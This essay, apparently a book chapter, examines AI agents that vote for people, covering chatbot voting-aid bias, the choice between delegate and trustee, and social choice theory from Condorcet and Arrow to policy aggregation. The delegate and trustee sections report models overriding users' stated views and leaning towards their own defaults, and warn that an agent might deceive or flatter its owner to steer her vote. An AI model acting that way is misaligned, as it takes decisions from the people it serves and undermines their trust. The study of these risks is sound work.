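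When there are more than two options, errors can shift votes from several options to a few. In *AP warns* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established websites that match voters to parties, ahead of the October 2025 parliamentary election. The chatbots' first recommendation was either the PVV, a far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, a green-left alliance, in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) gives the two parties' shares as 30% and 25%.

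These shares depend on which voters the authority simulated, so they would not be alarming if most of those voters' positions best matched the two parties. But according to the University of Amsterdam (2025), the chatbots almost never suggested some parties, including the Christian Democrats, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports that the authority did not consider the bias deliberate. The test compared the chatbots' answers with those of the matching websites, not with how anybody voted, and people choose parties for reasons that a questionnaire leaves out. That could explain some disagreement between a chatbot and a website, but it hardly explains why whole parties were almost absent.

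The same thing could happen in the decision about the plot. Suppose nine residents want the garden, six the apartments and four the depot. The agents correctly predict the choice of every apartment and depot supporter, but identify only three of the nine garden supporters and assign three of the others to the apartments and three to the depot. They are right about 13 of 19 people, or 68%, which is more accurate than the Stanford agents. Yet the apartments win with nine votes, the depot gets seven, and the garden, the most popular option, comes last with three.

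### Checking the predictions against a poll

A town could correct a biased result if it knew how often its agents misjudged each side's supporters. In the example with 46% for the garden, the agents correctly count 70% of garden supporters but also count 20% of apartment supporters as garden supporters. The garden's true share is therefore (46 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 52%. To find the 70% and the 20%, the town would have to ask a random group of residents how they wanted to vote and compare their answers with their agents' votes. It would have to do this for every decision, because a model's bias may change direction from one decision to the next.

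If the town is already polling residents, the predictions may add little. When predictions have a correlation of *r* with people's real answers, combining them with a large poll can cut the number of interviews needed for the same precision by a fraction of about *r*². Agents that are 75% accurate on both sides of a close vote have a correlation of about 0.5, so a poll of 750 people combined with their predictions would be about as precise as a poll of 1,000 alone. At the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues measured, the town would still need 960 interviews.

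Without such a poll, even many twins can be surprisingly uninformative. The average answer of Peng's twins missed the average human answer by about 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers note that asking ten people would be about as accurate.

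## Should the agent follow a person's stated view or its own judgment of their interests?

A study that scores agents by how often they match people's answers treats those answers as correct. Suppose the nurse tells her agent to vote for the apartments because she believes the rents will be subsidised, but the agent has read the council's plan, which includes no subsidy. The study would count a vote for the apartments as accurate and a vote for the garden as an error, even though she would prefer the garden to apartments at market rents.

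Political theorists call a representative a delegate if it does what the person says they want, and a trustee if it does what it judges best for the person.

### Burke and his colleague

Edmund Burke gave one of the best-known defences of the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on 3 November 1774, when the city elected him to Parliament. His colleague had told the voters that their instructions should bind the members they elected. Burke promised to give their wishes "great weight" but said he would betray the voters if he gave up his judgment for their opinion.

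Burke granted that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. But he thought it was a matter of reason, and that binding instructions settle a question before anyone has discussed it. The people who decide may then be 300 miles from the people who hear the arguments. He also denied that Parliament was a congress of ambassadors from rival interests. He thought a member, once elected, had to serve the whole nation, even when its interests conflicted with those of Bristol, the city he represented.

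The first argument suggests how the nurse and her agent could divide the work. Her view should count on whether a garden matters more than new homes, which is largely a matter of will. Her agent may know more than she does about whether the apartments would lower rents, which is a matter of judgment. The second argument fits AI representatives badly because each of them serves one person. Nineteen AI trustees would be the congress of ambassadors that Burke rejected, except that they would not take instructions.

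The case for a delegate is that the nurse knows what she values and has to live with the result. She can also check a delegate's vote against what she told it, whereas a trustee can defend almost any vote as being for her own good. Bristol's voters could at least vote Burke out. He went on to act against their wishes, and by 1780 they were so discontented that he withdrew from the election and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. The nurse could dismiss her agent too, but a replacement running on the same model would probably make the same judgment.

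### When a delegate has to use judgment

An agent that promises to do only what it is told still has to choose between a person's stated view and its own judgment of her interests. If the nurse has no view, as many survey respondents seem not to, the agent has no instruction to follow. If she wants both lower rents and no new buildings, any vote goes against something she said. And if she wants the apartments because she mistakenly believes they come with subsidised rents, the agent could vote for them because she said to, or against them because they won't give her what she wanted, and claim in either case to be doing what she asked.

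The Stanford class that trained voting agents ran into this difficulty. Hall and colleagues write in *Training AI to Govern for Us* that they were not sure what they thought on many issues. Sometimes the AI offered a principle that felt right once they read it. At other times they felt they were letting it think for them. An observer could hardly tell these cases apart, since in both a person reads a sentence and agrees with it.

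### A hundred invented voters

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how far the two roles diverge. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models then voted on behalf of each person on ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five where experts largely agree, such as limiting carbon emissions. The researchers also worded every policy the opposite way, so that supporting the original policy meant voting no.

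As a delegate, the model read the biography and predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it scored how good a yes and a no would be for the person, from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One version used a short-term and a long-term score:

*U* = *w* × short-term score + (1 − *w*) × long-term score,

where *w* is the weight on the short term. The other used a score *u* for each of six five-year periods:

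*U* = *u*₀ + *δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + … + *δ*⁵*u*₅.

If *δ* is 1, all thirty years count equally, and if it is close to 0, only the first five matter much. In both versions the trustee votes yes if yes has the higher total.

Maria, one of the imaginary voters, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored a yes vote 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 for the short term and 50 for the long term. The weighted totals are equal when both terms get the same weight (*w* = 0.5), so the trustee votes yes if the long term gets more than half the weight.

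Margaret is a Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance, and GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65. When it acted as her trustee, it scored yes at 85 for the short term and 90 for the long term, and no at 50 and 40. Yes wins however the two terms are weighted, so looking further ahead did not change her vote. The vote changed because GPT-4o was asked what would benefit her instead of what she would choose, so her belief in self-reliance no longer decided it.

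Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own position, without giving it a biography. These default positions leaned liberal on contested policies. The table gives the share of votes on those policies that matched the model's default, with the trustee weighted heavily towards the long term.

| Votes compared | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
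| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Incomes under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Incomes over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

Support for more immigration, averaged over the four models, rose from 59% to 92%. With the opposite wording, votes against limiting immigration rose less, from about 70% to 88%. Most of the overall shift came from Republican and low-income profiles, so a trustee was most likely to vote against the people whose views differed most from the model's.

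On the policies with expert agreement, the same shift looks like an improvement. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and agreement with the experts among Republican profiles rose from 68% to 87%. But the models' defaults almost always matched the experts' position, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees weighed evidence about people's interests or just followed their defaults. Researchers would need to test issues on which the model's default is wrong to tell the difference.

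Some of the trustee votes were also incoherent. GPT-4o mini voted to keep tariffs low for every profile, but when the policy was worded the opposite way, 97% of its votes supported raising them. Fulay and colleagues suspect this model was not capable enough to give reliable scores. The two larger models showed bigger gaps between delegate and trustee votes on contested policies, so a more capable model may not solve the bias.

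Margaret is invented, so nobody can ask her whether she would thank her trustee. Since a model wrote the biographies, the delegate votes may also be caricatures of how real people would vote. If real Republicans disagree with the models less than the invented ones do, the jump from 19% to 62% overstates the effect on them. Developers have since replaced all four models, and newer ones may have different defaults.

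No later study appears to have let real people compare a delegate with a trustee. The Stanford test counted every departure from a student's vote as an error, so an agent could score well only by acting as a delegate. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), real people briefed an AI agent either by writing instructions or by choosing between lotteries. Agents given the choices predicted people better than agents given the instructions. This is useful for building a delegate, at least for gambling, but it doesn't show when people would want their agent to overrule them.

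### What she would want if she knew more

Many writers look for a middle position, in which the agent does what the person would want if better informed. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour and may rest on mistakes, from their true preferences. These are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. He thought social decisions should count the true preferences, except those that come from malice or envy.

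In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has respected his decision but has not helped him. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition". He proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as far as their wishes agreed.

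He offered three rough measures of when such a guess becomes unsafe, which he called distance, spread and muddle. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The nurse would grasp the point about rents in a minute, but might need months of reading to accept a general theory of housing. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict each other. If spread and muddle are too high, the AI should not guess.

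The nurse may not have a single informed view. She may settle on the apartments if she reads about homelessness first, and on the garden if she reads about air quality first. Suppose an agent simulates 100 well-informed versions of her and 55 choose the apartments. A vote for the apartments would then represent a narrow majority of these simulated versions.

Not every change of mind comes from having more information. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept informed preferences as a partial solution for someone who is learning facts or discovering their own tastes. But preferences also change when people take up new ways of life or adapt to bad conditions. A resident who has given up hope of affording a flat may stop wanting one. Neither wish is better informed than the other, so an agent needs some other reason to choose between them.

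The agent's prediction is also hard to check, because no fully informed version of the nurse exists to ask. The town could test the simplest cases by giving a random group of residents the facts about the rents and seeing whether they changed their votes as their agents predicted. This works for a fact that takes a minute to explain, but not for a prediction about what someone would think after years of study.

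An agent can also mistake its own values for its owner's interests, as may have happened with the Republican profiles. Hall found that small changes of wording can flip an agent's recommendations, which suggests that this could easily happen. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* compared wordings that included "long-term shareholder value" and "stakeholder accountability", and either could pass for a description of an investor's real interests.

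Yudkowsky himself warned against using the idea in ordinary life. He wrote that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He added that an AI would call for different precautions, but he had in mind a superintelligence acting for all of humanity. An agent with one vote in a town of 19 is much more like a person helping a friend.

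### Standards for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should aim to meet standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in it, rather than to satisfy preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone cares about but may not carry over to a new situation. They point out that developers already use somewhat similar standards, because people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it themselves.

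They suggest that the standards for an assistant should include admitting uncertainty about what the person wants and leaving hard choices to them. The assistant should let the person's values develop without manipulating them, and should refuse to harm others. An agent that met these standards would tell the nurse about the rents and let her decide.

The agent would still need to know what she preferred, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept. A voting agent's main job is to enter someone's preference in a count, so the standards would mostly govern how it does that. They matter more for an assistant that organises a person's whole life.

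The stakeholders may be unable to agree on the standards. For that case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree on, but a hypothetical agreement is as hard to check as a hypothetical self. They also expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a ranking of outcomes. That seems right for the town, where residents who disagree about the plot might all accept that no agent may secretly vote against its instructions. An approach based on agreement can still depend on preferences, though, if they are used to define a good agreement. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also bases alignment on agreement, but it aims at mutual benefit, which it measures by people's preferences or welfare.

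Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that people with harmful values could negotiate harmful standards. They instead propose a fixed minimum, under which an AI should aim to solve the user's problem competently and only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. They concede that this list comes from a particular tradition, but argue that outside evidence can test each item, as facts can test accuracy. Under this minimum, the nurse's agent could not mislead her about the rents. The minimum would not settle the choice between the garden and the apartments, because Kazeev and Phan consider growth versus conservation one of the legitimate disagreements on which an AI should adapt to people.

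### Flagging a mistake and asking first

The town could make its agents delegates by default, and have them flag suspected mistakes and ask before departing from a stated view. Suppose 11 residents want the apartments and eight want the garden, but four of the 11 mistakenly expect subsidised rents. Strict delegates would choose the apartments, 11–8. Trustees who assumed that all four would switch would choose the garden, 12–7. If the agents instead tell the four about the rents and let them decide, the garden wins 10–9 if two switch and loses 10–9 if only one does. Those who don't switch may want the homes even without the subsidy, which the trustees could not know without asking.

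Flagging mistakes can also bias a vote. If the agents check only supporters of the apartments, every correction will help the garden. The town could reduce this risk by sending all residents the same corrections, with sources, including any that count against the garden.

The corrections must also be honest. Kazeev and Phan warn that an AI that aims only at good outcomes will learn to deceive people for their own good, because false confidence sometimes helps them. They compare this to flattery, in which an AI deceives people to win their approval. An agent convinced that the garden was best for the nurse might exaggerate the rents to persuade her. She would then give the instruction herself, and the agent would look like a perfect delegate.

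Asking takes up the nurse's time, and she may be on shift during the vote. She could leave a conditional instruction in advance, such as "the apartments if the rents are subsidised, otherwise the garden". The agent then has to judge only whether the rents are subsidised, which she can check afterwards. If the agent finds a problem she did not foresee, it could ask the town to postpone the vote. Yudkowsky similarly wanted an AI to need much stronger grounds for pushing people towards a particular future than for warning them off one. If the town won't postpone, an agent acting as her delegate should follow her last instruction and tell her about its doubts.

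Conditional instructions do not fully answer Burke's objection, because a person cannot write one for an argument that nobody has made yet. The problem is greater when agents debate for absent people, as in the online trials in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, which also raises the question of whether the outcome should bind those people.

She might reasonably give her agent more freedom over the colour of the benches than over the plot. Her neighbour might prefer his agent to act as a trustee on everything. The town would then count her stated view alongside an agent's estimate of his interests, without being able to tell the two kinds of ballot apart. Fulay and colleagues argue that people should know when a system departs from their expressed wishes. Each agent could record on the ballot whether it followed an instruction, predicted a view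 or used its own judgment, so that the town could see whether the winner depended on votes that no resident had chosen.

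## Why is there no neutral way to combine preferences?

Even if every resident had a settled ranking of the apartments (A), the depot (B) and the garden (C), and the agents had learned these rankings exactly, the town would still need a voting rule. The choice of rule can decide what the town builds.

### When majorities go in a circle

Majority preferences can form a cycle with only three residents. Suppose the first ranks the apartments first, the depot second and the garden third. The second resident's order is depot, garden, apartments, and the third's is garden, apartments, depot. Two of them prefer the apartments to the depot, two prefer the depot to the garden, and two prefer the garden to the apartments. Whatever the town builds, two of the three would have preferred another option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the discovery to the Marquis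 de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

Two votes in a row would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on their order. If the first vote is between the apartments and the depot, the apartments win and then lose to the garden. If it is between the depot and the garden, the depot wins and then loses to the apartments. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result.

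If all six rankings were equally likely, three voters would produce such a cycle about 6% of the time, and 19 voters about 8%. Real preferences are less random, and cycles seem to be rarer in practice.

### Three winners from 19 ballots

A town can have no cycle at all and still get different winners from different rules. Suppose the 19 agents submit these ballots:

| Ranking, best to worst | Residents |
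|---|---|
| Apartments, depot, garden | 3 |
| Apartments, garden, depot | 4 |
| Depot, apartments, garden | 2 |
| Depot, garden, apartments | 4 |
| Garden, depot, apartments | 6 |

The apartments win if only first places count, with seven to the other options' six each. Under the Borda count, the depot wins with 21 points to the garden's 20 and the apartments' 16. The garden is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others 10–9 head-to-head.

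Another common rule drops the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its ballots to those voters' next choices. Here the depot and the garden tie for fewest, so the result depends on how the town breaks the tie. If it drops the depot, the garden beats the apartments 10–9. If it drops the garden, the depot beats the apartments 12–7.

The garden loses no matter how many points a second place is worth, even though a majority prefers it to each of the other two options. If a first place is worth one point and a second place *s* points, with *s* between 0 and 1, the totals are 7 + 2*s* for the apartments, 6 + 9*s* for the depot and 6 + 8*s* for the garden. The apartments win when *s* is below 1/7, and the depot wins when *s* is above 1/7.

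The apartments are the hardest of the three results to defend. Ten residents rank them last, so counting first places elects the option that a majority likes least. The choice between the depot and the garden is much closer. A garden supporter can point out that ten residents would vote to replace the depot with the garden, and a depot supporter can answer that only four residents rank the depot last, while five rank the garden last.

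### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his successors studied particular voting rules. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow began instead with conditions that a good rule might have to meet, and asked which rules met them. In their modern form, there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible preference profile.
- Social ordering: the answer is always a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
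- Weak Pareto: if every resident prefers the garden to the depot, the town's ranking puts the garden above the depot.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no resident whose every strict preference becomes the town's, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the town's order of any two options depends only on how the residents order those two.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule for combining the rankings of two or more people meets all five.

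The Borda count shows how a rule can break independence. Suppose the two residents who rank the depot first, the apartments second and the garden third move the apartments to last place. No one has changed how they rank the depot against the garden, but the garden gains two points and now beats the depot 22–21. Counting first places also breaks independence, while head-to-head majorities satisfy it but can produce a cycle.

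One proof uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive if the town's ranking puts one option above another whenever every member of the group does, regardless of what anyone else prefers. All 19 residents together are decisive, by the weak Pareto condition. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups are decisive, down to a single person.

The first step is to show that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose a group can get A ranked above C even when everybody else disagrees. Suppose also that its members rank B first, A second and C last, while everybody else ranks A last. Everybody prefers B to A, so the town must put B above A. The group gets A above C, so the town must also put B above C to avoid a cycle. But the people outside the group may have ranked B and C in either order, so by independence the group gets B above C however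 the others rank them. Similar steps extend the group's power to every pair.

Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts. The first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone else ranks them C, A, B, the same three rankings that produced the cycle. Both parts prefer B to C, so the town ranks B above C. If the town also ranks A above C, the first part has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. If not, C is at least level with A, so B is above A, and the second part has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. Either way, one of the two parts is decisive. Repeatedly splitting the decisive part eventually leaves a single resident who always prevails and is therefore a dictator.

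The proof works only when there are at least three options. With two, majority voting meets all five conditions. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for two options that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie.

### How much the theorem rules out

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow had shown democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, to be an incoherent illusion. But Arrow proved only that every rule breaks at least one of his conditions on some set of ballots, not that every set causes trouble. On the 19 ballots, head-to-head majorities produce a consistent ranking of garden, depot, apartments. And ten residents rank the apartments last, whichever rule is used.

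Other critics reject one of the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds surprisingly little in the literature to justify independence of irrelevant alternatives. It describes an objection by Gerry Mackie, who thinks the word "irrelevant" is misleading. When we ask whether voters in the 2000 American presidential election preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, it seems right to ignore how they would have ranked Abraham Lincoln. But independence also requires us to ignore how they ranked Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

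Even a dictator in Arrow's sense may have no power. The encyclopedia gives the example of a committee of three in which one member always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. He is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows. The example works only if some combinations of preferences cannot arise, but a town that audited its agents by looking for one that always won could still mistake an agent that merely copied its neighbour for the most powerful one.

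### Escapes that use only rankings

Some disagreements can't produce a cycle. Suppose the town has decided on apartments and is choosing between two, four and six storeys. Each resident has a favourite height and likes the others less the further they are from it, which economists call single-peaked preferences. If seven residents want two storeys, five want four and seven want six, then four storeys beats each of the others 12–7, even though it is the first choice of the fewest residents. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other when voters are lined up by their favourites.

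The residents' preferences about the plot are not single-peaked. If they were, some option would sit in the middle and nobody would rank it last, but each of the three options comes last on somebody's ballot. The ballots still have a Condorcet winner, so single-peaked preferences are sufficient for one but not necessary. Single-peakedness can also fail if residents care about rent as well as height, and majority preferences can then cycle again.

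A town cannot decree that its residents' preferences line up. Some evidence suggests that discussion moves people closer to this pattern, perhaps because they come to agree on what the dispute is about. An agent could have the same effect by presenting every decision to its owner as a question of cost, but the agent would then be choosing what the dispute is about.

Lotteries offer another escape. Let *m*(*x*, *y*) be the number of residents who prefer *x* to *y* minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*. A maximal lottery gives each option *x* a probability *p*(*x*) such that, for every option *y*,

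∑ *p*(*x*) *m*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all options *x*. On average, no option would beat the lottery in a majority vote. With the three residents whose preferences form a cycle, each option gets a one-third chance. On the 19 ballots, the garden gets all of the probability because it is the Condorcet winner. *Jackpot!*, a 2025 paper listed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), applies the idea to language models.

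In a simpler lottery, the town draws one ballot at random and builds whatever that resident ranks first. Nobody has a reason to misreport their favourite, but the apartments have a 37% chance of winning even though a majority ranks them last. Lotteries are fairer when a decision recurs, because people who lose one draw may win the next, but the town will build on this plot only once.

The town could also drop one of Arrow's conditions. Giving up independence allows the Borda count, but then a resident may gain by ranking a rival option insincerely low. Relaxing the requirement for a full ranking is less promising. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be consistent with one another but ties need not be, any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some group a veto. If that group includes all 19 residents, any one of them can stop the town from preferring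 one option to another. Because the residents disagree about every pair of options, all three would tie.

### Counting how much people care

The rules so far ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. One way to measure this is to offer them gambles. Suppose the nurse gives the garden 10, the apartments 9 and the depot 0. If the gaps between her numbers measure the strength of her preferences, she should be indifferent between getting the apartments for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the garden and a 10% chance of the depot.

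John Harsanyi used gambles in his aggregation theorem of 1955. He assumed that each person judges a gamble by its expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group follows its members whenever they all agree. Apart from a constant, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*₁₉*U*₁₉(*x*).

The reason is that if two gambles give every resident the same expected utility, every resident is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the residents' utilities. The group's utility for an even gamble must also lie halfway between its utilities for the two outcomes, which rules out any formula except a weighted sum. Writers on AI alignment often use the theorem to argue that an AI serving many people should maximise such a sum, according to Zhi-Xuan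 and colleagues, who dispute that conclusion.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose the nurse gives the garden 10 and the apartments 4, while her neighbour gives the garden 6 and the apartments 10. With equal weights, the garden wins 16–14. If the neighbour's agent doubles all his numbers, the apartments win 24–22, even though he would still make the same choices between gambles.

Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he used only people's rankings of the options. Amartya Sen later proved that an impossibility like Arrow's remains even if we measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, unless those strengths can be compared between people.

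The town could make the scores comparable by convention, giving everybody's favourite option 1 and least favourite 0. But this treats a resident who barely cares the same as one whose home is at stake. It also makes each person's influence depend on which options are listed. With only the garden and the apartments on the list, the nurse's scores are 1 and 0. If the council adds the depot, which she detests, those scores become 1 and 0.9, and her influence on the choice between the garden and the apartments falls by nine-tenths.

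Even when people agree on the weights, a weighted sum may leave out an aspect of fairness. If the nurse and her neighbour want different things equally badly, giving the nurse her way for certain and tossing a coin may have the same weighted sum. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance. A defender of Harsanyi could answer that if people value a fair chance, their utilities should already include it.

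Grades are a more modest way to record extra information. Each agent could grade each option good, acceptable or poor, and the town could rank the options by their median grade, which is the tenth of 19 when listed in order. This meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades instead of rankings, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that grades lay outside his theorem. But the method works only if residents use the words in the same way. If the nurse's "acceptable" is her neighbour's "good", the grades may contain no more comparable information than rankings do, and a problem much like Arrow's returns.

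### What a majority can cost

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure in 2006 of how much a town can lose by ignoring intensity. They called it distortion. It assumes that utilities are comparable, usually by having each person divide one point among the options:

distortion = max (highest total utility of any option / total utility of the option chosen).

The maximum covers all utilities that fit the ballots. A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the option with the highest total utility.

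Suppose only the apartments and the garden are left. Ten residents value the apartments at 0.6 and the garden at 0.4, while nine value the apartments at 0 and the garden at 1. The majority chooses the apartments, even though their total value is 10 × 0.6 = 6 and the garden's is 10 × 0.4 + 9 × 1 = 13.

The loss could be even larger with the same votes. If the ten are almost indifferent and divide their points nearly equally, the totals are about 5 and 14, a ratio of 2.8. A third option can increase the loss further. On the town's 19 ballots, the seven residents who rank the apartments first may hardly care which option wins. The six who rank the depot first may value only the depot, and the six who rank the garden first may like the depot almost as much as the garden. The depot would then be worth nearly five times as much as the apartments, which win with the most first-place votes.

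These are worst cases, and most sets of utilities that fit the ballots would produce smaller losses. The comparison between 13 and 6 also depends on a point being worth the same to everyone. Someone who thinks people deserve an equal say, however strongly they feel, might see nothing wrong with ten residents outvoting nine. If the town did add up intensities, the agents would have a reason to exaggerate them.

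### Separate votes on connected questions

An AI representative could vote on each issue separately. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, argued for voting avatars of this kind. Separate votes create a new difficulty when the issues are connected.

Suppose the town can pay for either a tram or a library from its current budget, but needs a tax rise to pay for both. Three residents vote as follows:

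| | Tram | Library | Tax rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second resident | Yes | No | No |
| Third resident | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident has a plan the town could carry out, but the majorities approve both projects and refuse to pay for them, a plan no resident supports.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that replacing majority voting with another procedure does not solve the problem if the new procedure must meet three conditions. It must accept any combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all people alike, and decide every proposition in the same way, based only on the votes on that proposition. No procedure that meets these conditions always produces collective judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything they logically imply.

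Of the three residents, two support the tram, two support the library, and two support the statement that the town should not build both. A procedure that treats all people equally and all propositions equally must accept all three propositions or reject all three, and either result is contradictory. If it accepts them, the town must build both projects and also not build both. If it rejects them, the town must build neither project, but rejecting the third proposition means it must build both.

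One of List and Pettit's examples shows an even sharper conflict between a majority and its own premises. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities think that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three employees oppose the purchase.

Groups can avoid inconsistency if they give something up. The town could vote on the tram and the library and let those results decide the tax, but taxes would then rise against the wishes of two residents in three. If it voted on the tax first, it would then have to choose one project, and the first resident would have the casting vote. As List and Pettit point out, people often disagree about which questions come first. The town could also require a large majority. With *k* propositions, accepting only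 those with more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes guarantees consistency. For the tram, the library and building both, that means more than two-thirds, or at least 13 of 19 residents. The three residents in the table split two to one on every proposition, so this rule would leave all three undecided.

This matters for Hidalgo's plan to split party programmes into separate issues. There is a serious case for splitting them. In *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, Besley and Coate (2008) argue that when citizens have one vote for a candidate who will decide many issues, policy on a particular issue can end up far from what most people want. Letting citizens vote directly on that issue can bring policy closer to their views, though Besley and Coate add important caveats.

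A bundle of projects can pass even when a majority opposes each project in it. Suppose five residents vote on a package of three projects, and each supports the package if they like most of it. The first likes projects 1 and 2, the second likes 1 and 3, the third likes 2 and 3, and the other two like none of them. The package passes 3–2, although each project would lose 3–2 on its own. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) found that bundles do slightly more good than harm on average, but that someone acting in bad faith can design them to defeat majorities. The analysis treats the issues as independent, so it does not cover cases like the tram and the library.

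The town could instead let agents rank complete, affordable plans. That would rule out an unfunded programme, but Arrow's theorem applies to plans as it does to any other options. The first resident might rank both projects first, then the tram alone, then the library alone. The second might rank the tram first, then the library, then both, and the third might rank the library first, then both, then the tram. The majority preferences would again form a cycle. The number of plans also grows quickly with the number of issues, since ten yes-or-no issues can be combined in 1,024 ways. Agents might manage to rank that many plans, but residents could hardly check the rankings.

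### Sharing out decisions

When a town makes many decisions, dividing them fairly between groups may be a better aim than picking one winner. If the same ten residents outvote the same nine on ten plots, the ten get their way on every plot under majority rule. A proportional rule would give each group its way on about five. Proportionality also works for budgets, committees and lists of statements meant to represent a town's opinions.

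The residents cannot share a single plot in this way, but they can share the power to reject options. Under what the economist Hervé Moulin called the proportional veto core, a group can reject roughly the same share of the options as its share of the voters. With three options and 19 residents, any seven who agree can reject one option. Ten residents rank the apartments last, so they can reject them even though the apartments have the most first places. Only five rank the garden last and four the depot, so both survive. The rule protects large minorities from the outcome they like least, but it does not settle the closest contest, between the garden and the depot.

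An AI that runs a service makes thousands of connected decisions. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies how to combine preferences over whole policies, where a policy is a rule for what the AI does in every situation. In its test problem, an inspector can check one of five warehouses at a time or do nothing, and each warehouse may be normal, at risk or having an incident. That makes 3⁵ = 243 situations with six possible actions in each, and therefore 6²⁴³ fixed policies. This number has 190 digits, so nobody could write out a ranking of all the policies.

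Adding up everybody's scores would avoid the need for a ranking, but doubling one person's scores could change the chosen policy, just as it did for the nurse's neighbour. Alamdari and colleagues instead describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. Each policy becomes a point in a solid shape with many dimensions. Person *i*'s rank for a policy *π* is then

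*F*ᵢ(*π*) = volume of policies that *i* likes no more than *π* / volume of all policies.

A rank of 0.8 means that the person likes the policy at least as much as 80% of the alternatives. Doubling the person's scores does not change the rank. With these ranks, the Borda count chooses the policy with the highest sum across people. Another rule, which Alamdari and colleagues call max-quantile, chooses the policy whose lowest rank from any person is as high as possible.

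They prove that some policy always gives everybody a rank of at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, however many people there are and however much they disagree. Suppose three residents hold a lottery over the three uses for the plot, and each cares only about avoiding a different one. If every option gets a one-third chance, each resident likes this lottery better than 4/9 of all possible lotteries, which gives it a rank of 4/9. No other lottery gives all three a higher rank. The highest rank that can be guaranteed to everybody falls towards 37% as the number of situations and actions grows.

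The guarantee is modest, because a policy can meet it without taking account of anybody's preferences. Alamdari and colleagues prove it using one such policy, the point at the shape's centre of mass, so their max-quantile method searches for a policy that does better. Winning policies can also be hard to find. When only first choices count, no efficient method can reliably find even a good approximation to the winner, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

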